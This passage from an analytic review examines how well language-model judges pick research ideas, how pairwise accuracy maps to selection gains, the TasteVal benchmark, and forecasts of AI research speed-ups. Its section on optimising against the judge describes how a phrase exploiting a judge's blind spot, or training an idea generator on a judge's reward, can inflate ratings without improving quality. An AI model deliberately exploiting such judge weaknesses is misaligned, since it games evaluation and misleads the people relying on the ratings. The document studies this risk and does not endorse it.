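Igoe and colleagues came closer to steering when they used their judge to choose the next experiment for testing a hypothesis. Their method estimates how much each experiment would reduce the judge's uncertainty. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, so that settling it completely would provide 1 bit of information. An experiment that is equally likely to raise the probability to 90% or lower it to 10% would provide 0.53 bits, while one that could only move it to 60% or 40% would provide 0.03 bits.

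With the trained judge, this method gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model did when asked to choose experiments. The two approaches differ in both the judge and the way of choosing, so the judge's training may explain only part of the advantage. The method also requires someone to decide beforehand that the hypothesis is worth testing.

Other studies test whether what an AI system learns from research in one area helps it in another. *Unsatz* (2026) gave agents the final program from one investigation before they began another, either in a related world with the same mechanism or in an unrelated one. This is a good design, because help that appeared in both worlds could not have come from knowing the mechanism. In 35 comparisons, agents with the program solved the related world six times and agents without it four times, a difference too small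 to show that the program helped. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that training for discovery in genomics did not give models a general ability that extended to discoveries about materials. The genomics data affected their success with materials only when they had also trained on materials data.

Experience from another field can also do harm. *RecurSciBench* (2026) let agents gain experience on modelling tasks in one science and then tested them in four. One system's physics score improved by 5.1% after experience in physics, but fell by 0.9% to 8.7% after experience in any of the other sciences. General rules, such as checking a model on held-back data that resembles the final test, sometimes helped in a new field. But the same system learned from physics that simple, smooth models beat complex ones on small datasets. When it later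 estimated the chlorophyll in leaves from images, it followed this rule and mixed a simple model into its more complex ones. All three of its attempts scored lower than every attempt it had made before learning the rule.

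## What selecting ideas with an imperfect judge gains and risks

Someone choosing one idea out of a hundred can benefit from a judge that is only slightly better than chance. The benefit depends on the number of ideas and on how closely the judge's ratings follow their true quality. A simple formula relates this benefit to the pairwise accuracy that most studies report.

### From accuracy to a better choice

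Suppose the true quality of ideas follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and so do the judge's ratings. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and call the correlation between them *r*. For two ideas drawn at random, the difference in ratings and the difference in quality also have a correlation of *r*. The judge chooses correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

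accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

On TASTE, Anthropic's test of judgement about AI safety proposals, the best model scored 60% and the researchers 77%. These scores correspond to *r* values of 0.31 and 0.75. The formula for *r* doesn't apply to order-consistent accuracy, which has a different chance level.

The highest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. These are the ratings one can expect the top-rated idea to have. Part of a high rating is luck, so the idea's true quality averages only *r* times its rating:

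expected gain = *r* × expected highest of *n* draws

| Pairwise accuracy | *r* | Gain from choosing among 10 | Gain from choosing among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations above the average idea. An idea with a gain of 0.48 is better than about 68% of ideas, and one with a gain of 1.88 is better than about 97%.

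The 60% judge would need about 6,000 ideas to do as well as the 77% judge with ten. An AI system can easily write 6,000 ideas, but improving the judge would usually be a better use of the effort. The ratings also make the top-rated idea look better than it is. With the 60% judge, the top-rated of 100 ideas is rated 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 0.77 above.

### Why test scores overstate the gain

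The formula applies to pairs drawn at random, but many tests use only clear-cut pairs. A judge with an *r* of 0.31 gets 60% of random pairs right, but about 73% of pairs whose true quality differs by at least two standard deviations. Someone who put 73% into the formula would get an *r* of 0.65 and expect twice the real gain.

Both TASTE scores have this problem, because the test kept only proposals that researchers had scored at least two points apart. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.09 and a gain of 0.14 from choosing among ten proposals.

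The expert preferences used as the reference standard may also be a poor measure of quality. Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.31 with experts' preferences, and those preferences have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If the ratings are related to quality only through the experts' preferences, their correlation with quality is 0.31 × 0.5, or 0.155. The gain from choosing among ten ideas then falls from 0.48 to 0.24.

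### Shared errors and rare breakthroughs

Averaging several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. It raises the correlation with quality from *r* to

*r* × √(*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*))

where *k* is the number of judges and *c* is the correlation between any two judges' ratings. Three judges with an *r* of 0.31 would reach 0.49 together if they had no errors in common, but only 0.33 if their ratings had a correlation of 0.8. When Tu and colleagues had AI agents rank laboratory results, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the measurements and 0.52 with one another. On those figures, even an unlimited number of similar agents would reach only about 0.46.

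The ideas can also share a flaw. If 100 proposals all rely on the same unsuitable dataset, so does the top-rated one. Near-duplicates reduce the number of distinct ideas to choose from. Si and colleagues' idea-writing system produced 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were clearly different. For a judge with an *r* of 0.31, choosing among 200 ideas gains 0.85, compared with 1.12 for 4,000.

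Rare breakthroughs cause a different problem, because pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, however much the two ideas differ in value. In a pool of 99 ordinary ideas worth between 1 and 2 units each and one breakthrough worth 1,000, a judge that ranks the ordinary ideas perfectly but puts the breakthrough last is right on 98% of pairs, and it chooses an idea worth at most 2. A judge that recognises the breakthrough but guesses about everything else chooses the breakthrough, despite being right on only 51% of pairs. Choosing at random would yield about 11 units on average, which is more than the judge with 98% accuracy achieves.

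Real judges may well share the first judge's weakness, because expert reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than at agreeing on the best ones.

When many groups follow the same judge, they also lose variety. Suppose ten groups each test one of the same ten ideas. If they all follow a judge with an *r* of 0.31, they all test the same idea, which is on average 0.48 standard deviations better than an ordinary one. If each chooses at random, they test six or seven different ideas, and the best of these is on average about 1.3 standard deviations better than an ordinary one. Choosing at random gives a typical group a worse idea, but the field as a whole finds a better one.

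### Optimising against the judge

These calculations assume that nobody wrote the ideas to get high ratings from the judge. Even then, a blind spot in the judge can cause problems. Suppose one idea in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge rate it above everything else, and that such ideas are of average quality. The table shows the results when *r* is 0.31 for all other ideas.

| Ideas to choose from | Gain without the blind spot | Chance that the winner contains the phrase | Gain with the blind spot |
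|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Using an imperfect judge to choose from more ideas helps at first and then does harm. Almost nobody would notice the judge's blind spot on a test of ordinary pairs of ideas. Training a model to produce ideas the judge rates highly is riskier than choosing from a fixed collection, because the training makes whatever the judge rates highly more common.

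Scientific Thinker, the idea-writing model from Tong and colleagues, learned in this way. For each paper, it wrote a group of ideas, a version of Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and the reward was an idea's share of wins:

reward = number of ideas beaten ÷ (number of ideas in the group − 1)

In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the ideas are excellent or useless. The training can therefore favour the better ideas in a group, but the rewards don't show whether the ideas are improving overall. If every idea in a group has the same flaw, none of them loses because of it.

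When three other language models voted on the ideas, the larger trained model beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on papers released after the training period. If the voters' ratings follow a bell curve, a win rate of 81.5% means that training raised the average rating by about 1.27 standard deviations. Having the voters pick the best of six ideas from the untrained model would give the same increase. Using a judge that had not learned to predict citations gave a win rate of 73.0%, equivalent to picking the best of about three.

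Quality may have risen much less than the ratings. If the voters' *r* were 0.31 and training had worked like ordinary selection, quality would have risen by about 0.39 standard deviations. If the model had only learned to write in a way that language models like, quality might not have risen at all. The study has no expert ratings or experiments to show which happened, and Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the ideas. The physics plans give reason to worry, because models rated them well above human plans but physicists did not.

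Scientific Thinker's results against stronger models are also hard to interpret. Its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. It beat the first two and lost to Gemini. But the same three models judged the comparisons by vote, so a bias toward their own style could have affected the results in either direction.

The reward may also make ideas less varied, because it gives an idea no credit for differing from the others in its group. Tong and colleagues did not report whether the ideas became more alike, and they list recognising distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

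### Research taste as a multiplier

Some forecasts of AI progress use research judgement as a number that multiplies the value of every experiment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the main example. It separates coding, which determines how quickly a company can carry out experiments, from research taste, which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The two combine as

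research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1. A company with a taste of 2 learns as much from 100 experiments as a company with a taste of 1 learns from 200.

Two parameters determine how fast AI's taste grows. One is how much better a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is than the median researcher. The other, called the slope, is how many standard deviations of human ability AI gains in a year of progress at the 2025 pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new values from the forecasters Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo. The last column shows what these values imply if each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount.

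| Forecaster | Top researcher compared with median | Slope | Growth in taste per year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 times | 2.1 | 2.4 times |
| Lifland | 4 times | 2.3 | 2.8 times |
| Halstead | 4.35 times | 2.69 | 3.6 times |
| Kokotajlo | 4 times | 3 | 3.8 times |

The growth in taste matters most once AI does all the research. Each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Suppose that every doubling of AI capability makes the next doubling twice as hard but makes taste 2.5 times as good. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8 years, and the third takes 0.64 years. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity because progress keeps accelerating, without more computing power or better coding, until it approaches physical limits. If taste became only 1.6 times as good with each doubling, the second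 would take 1.25 years and progress would slow.

A modest change in the parameters can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, but there is little evidence for their values. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies what a researcher gets from an experiment by the same factor. The support for this assumption includes a survey with 12 responses, and no data exist to test it beyond the human range. If a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, the assumption implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

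### Measuring the multiplier

Lifland and Halstead chose their new values partly because of early results from *TasteVal*, a benchmark from the group P-Zero Research. It measures taste as a saving in computing time. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. Each attempt at one of the eight AI research tasks can use up to 40 hours on one processor. The score is

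compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs

with both times measured to the same result. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding for the model, because P-Zero averaged its results over six attempts but counted only the best attempt on each task from the 24 experts it recruited. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

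Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final results, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a simple baseline, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

The two trends can differ because improvements become harder to find as a project goes on. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the last 5%. A model that reaches 95% in 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches 100% in the same time has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier doubles for a gain of only 5 percentage points, so a forecast based on it is sensitive to small differences in score near the expert's level.

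P-Zero put its trend into the AI Futures Model as an illustration. The model's probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. P-Zero calls these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because they assume taste improves as fast in real AI research as it does on the benchmark.

The estimated growth of taste depends heavily on the period chosen. P-Zero also compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' general ability. The multiplier doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index since December 2025, and with every 15.7-point rise before that. If the index rises 15 points a year, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes, taste would grow about 9.6 times a year on the recent trend and about 1.9 times on the earlier one. The forecasters' values of 2.8 to 3.8 lie between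 the two.

*TasteVal* also gives its models a quick and reliable score after every experiment, which researchers often lack. In versions of four tasks without this score, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. Both models made their own tests to replace the score, but Opus 4.5's tests were themselves imperfect judges, often predicting the real results poorly.

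The tasks provide little evidence about breakthroughs. A language model sorted 540 of the submissions by novelty and found none with a major component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either. Most of the better submissions combined known methods.

### Disputes over the forecasts

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) greatly shortened their AI timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, in 2027.

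One of their methods extends the growth of research taste in a straight line and gives a date of July or September 2027. Another runs the AI Futures Model many times and keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure. In the median one of those, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But this estimate is an inference from the overall speed of progress, so AI could have much poorer taste if something other than taste caused the speed-up.

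Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training explained little of it, but did not rule out more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling the usual computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more computing power.

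Tadepalli also doubts researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which reached 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. However, the question compared the newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

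Another objection is that taste may not be a single ability. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) divides it into "transfer" (judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at large scale) and "validity" (judging whether the measured gain reflects anything of real value). AI can learn transfer from repeated experiments, but validity is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations a year, ronbodkin's model predicts that AI will start to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If validity improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the predicted date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, but the 20-month delay shows how much the forecast depends on validity.

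### Which measurements could set the parameter

Pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine the multiplier, because it doesn't show how much more a good idea is worth than an average one. For example, a judge with an *r* of 0.31 might choose one of ten experiments. If an experiment one standard deviation better than average is worth 1.5 times as much as an average one, the judge's choice is typically worth about 1.2 times as much as an average one. If that better experiment is worth three times as much, the judge's choice is typically worth about 1.7 times as much. Expert preferences, citations and journal tiers don't measure this difference in value, however accurately a model predicts them.

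Forecasts of experimental results are more useful, provided the records include failures and the size of every effect. One could then calculate how much progress a laboratory would have made by running only the experiments a model rated highly. Epoch AI's test, in which the task was to invent a training method, measured progress directly, but calculating a multiplier from it would require a human comparison on the same budget.

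*TasteVal* compares models and people under the same conditions, so it comes closest to what the forecasters need. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes how well researchers choose what to explore from how much they learn from each observation, and a compute multiplier reflects both. The AI Futures Project counts both as taste, so such a multiplier suits its model. But about three experts per task are far too few to show how much better a one-in-a-thousand researcher is than the median one. The experts also all worked on problems set by P-Zero, whereas the forecasters' parameter includes choosing what to work on.
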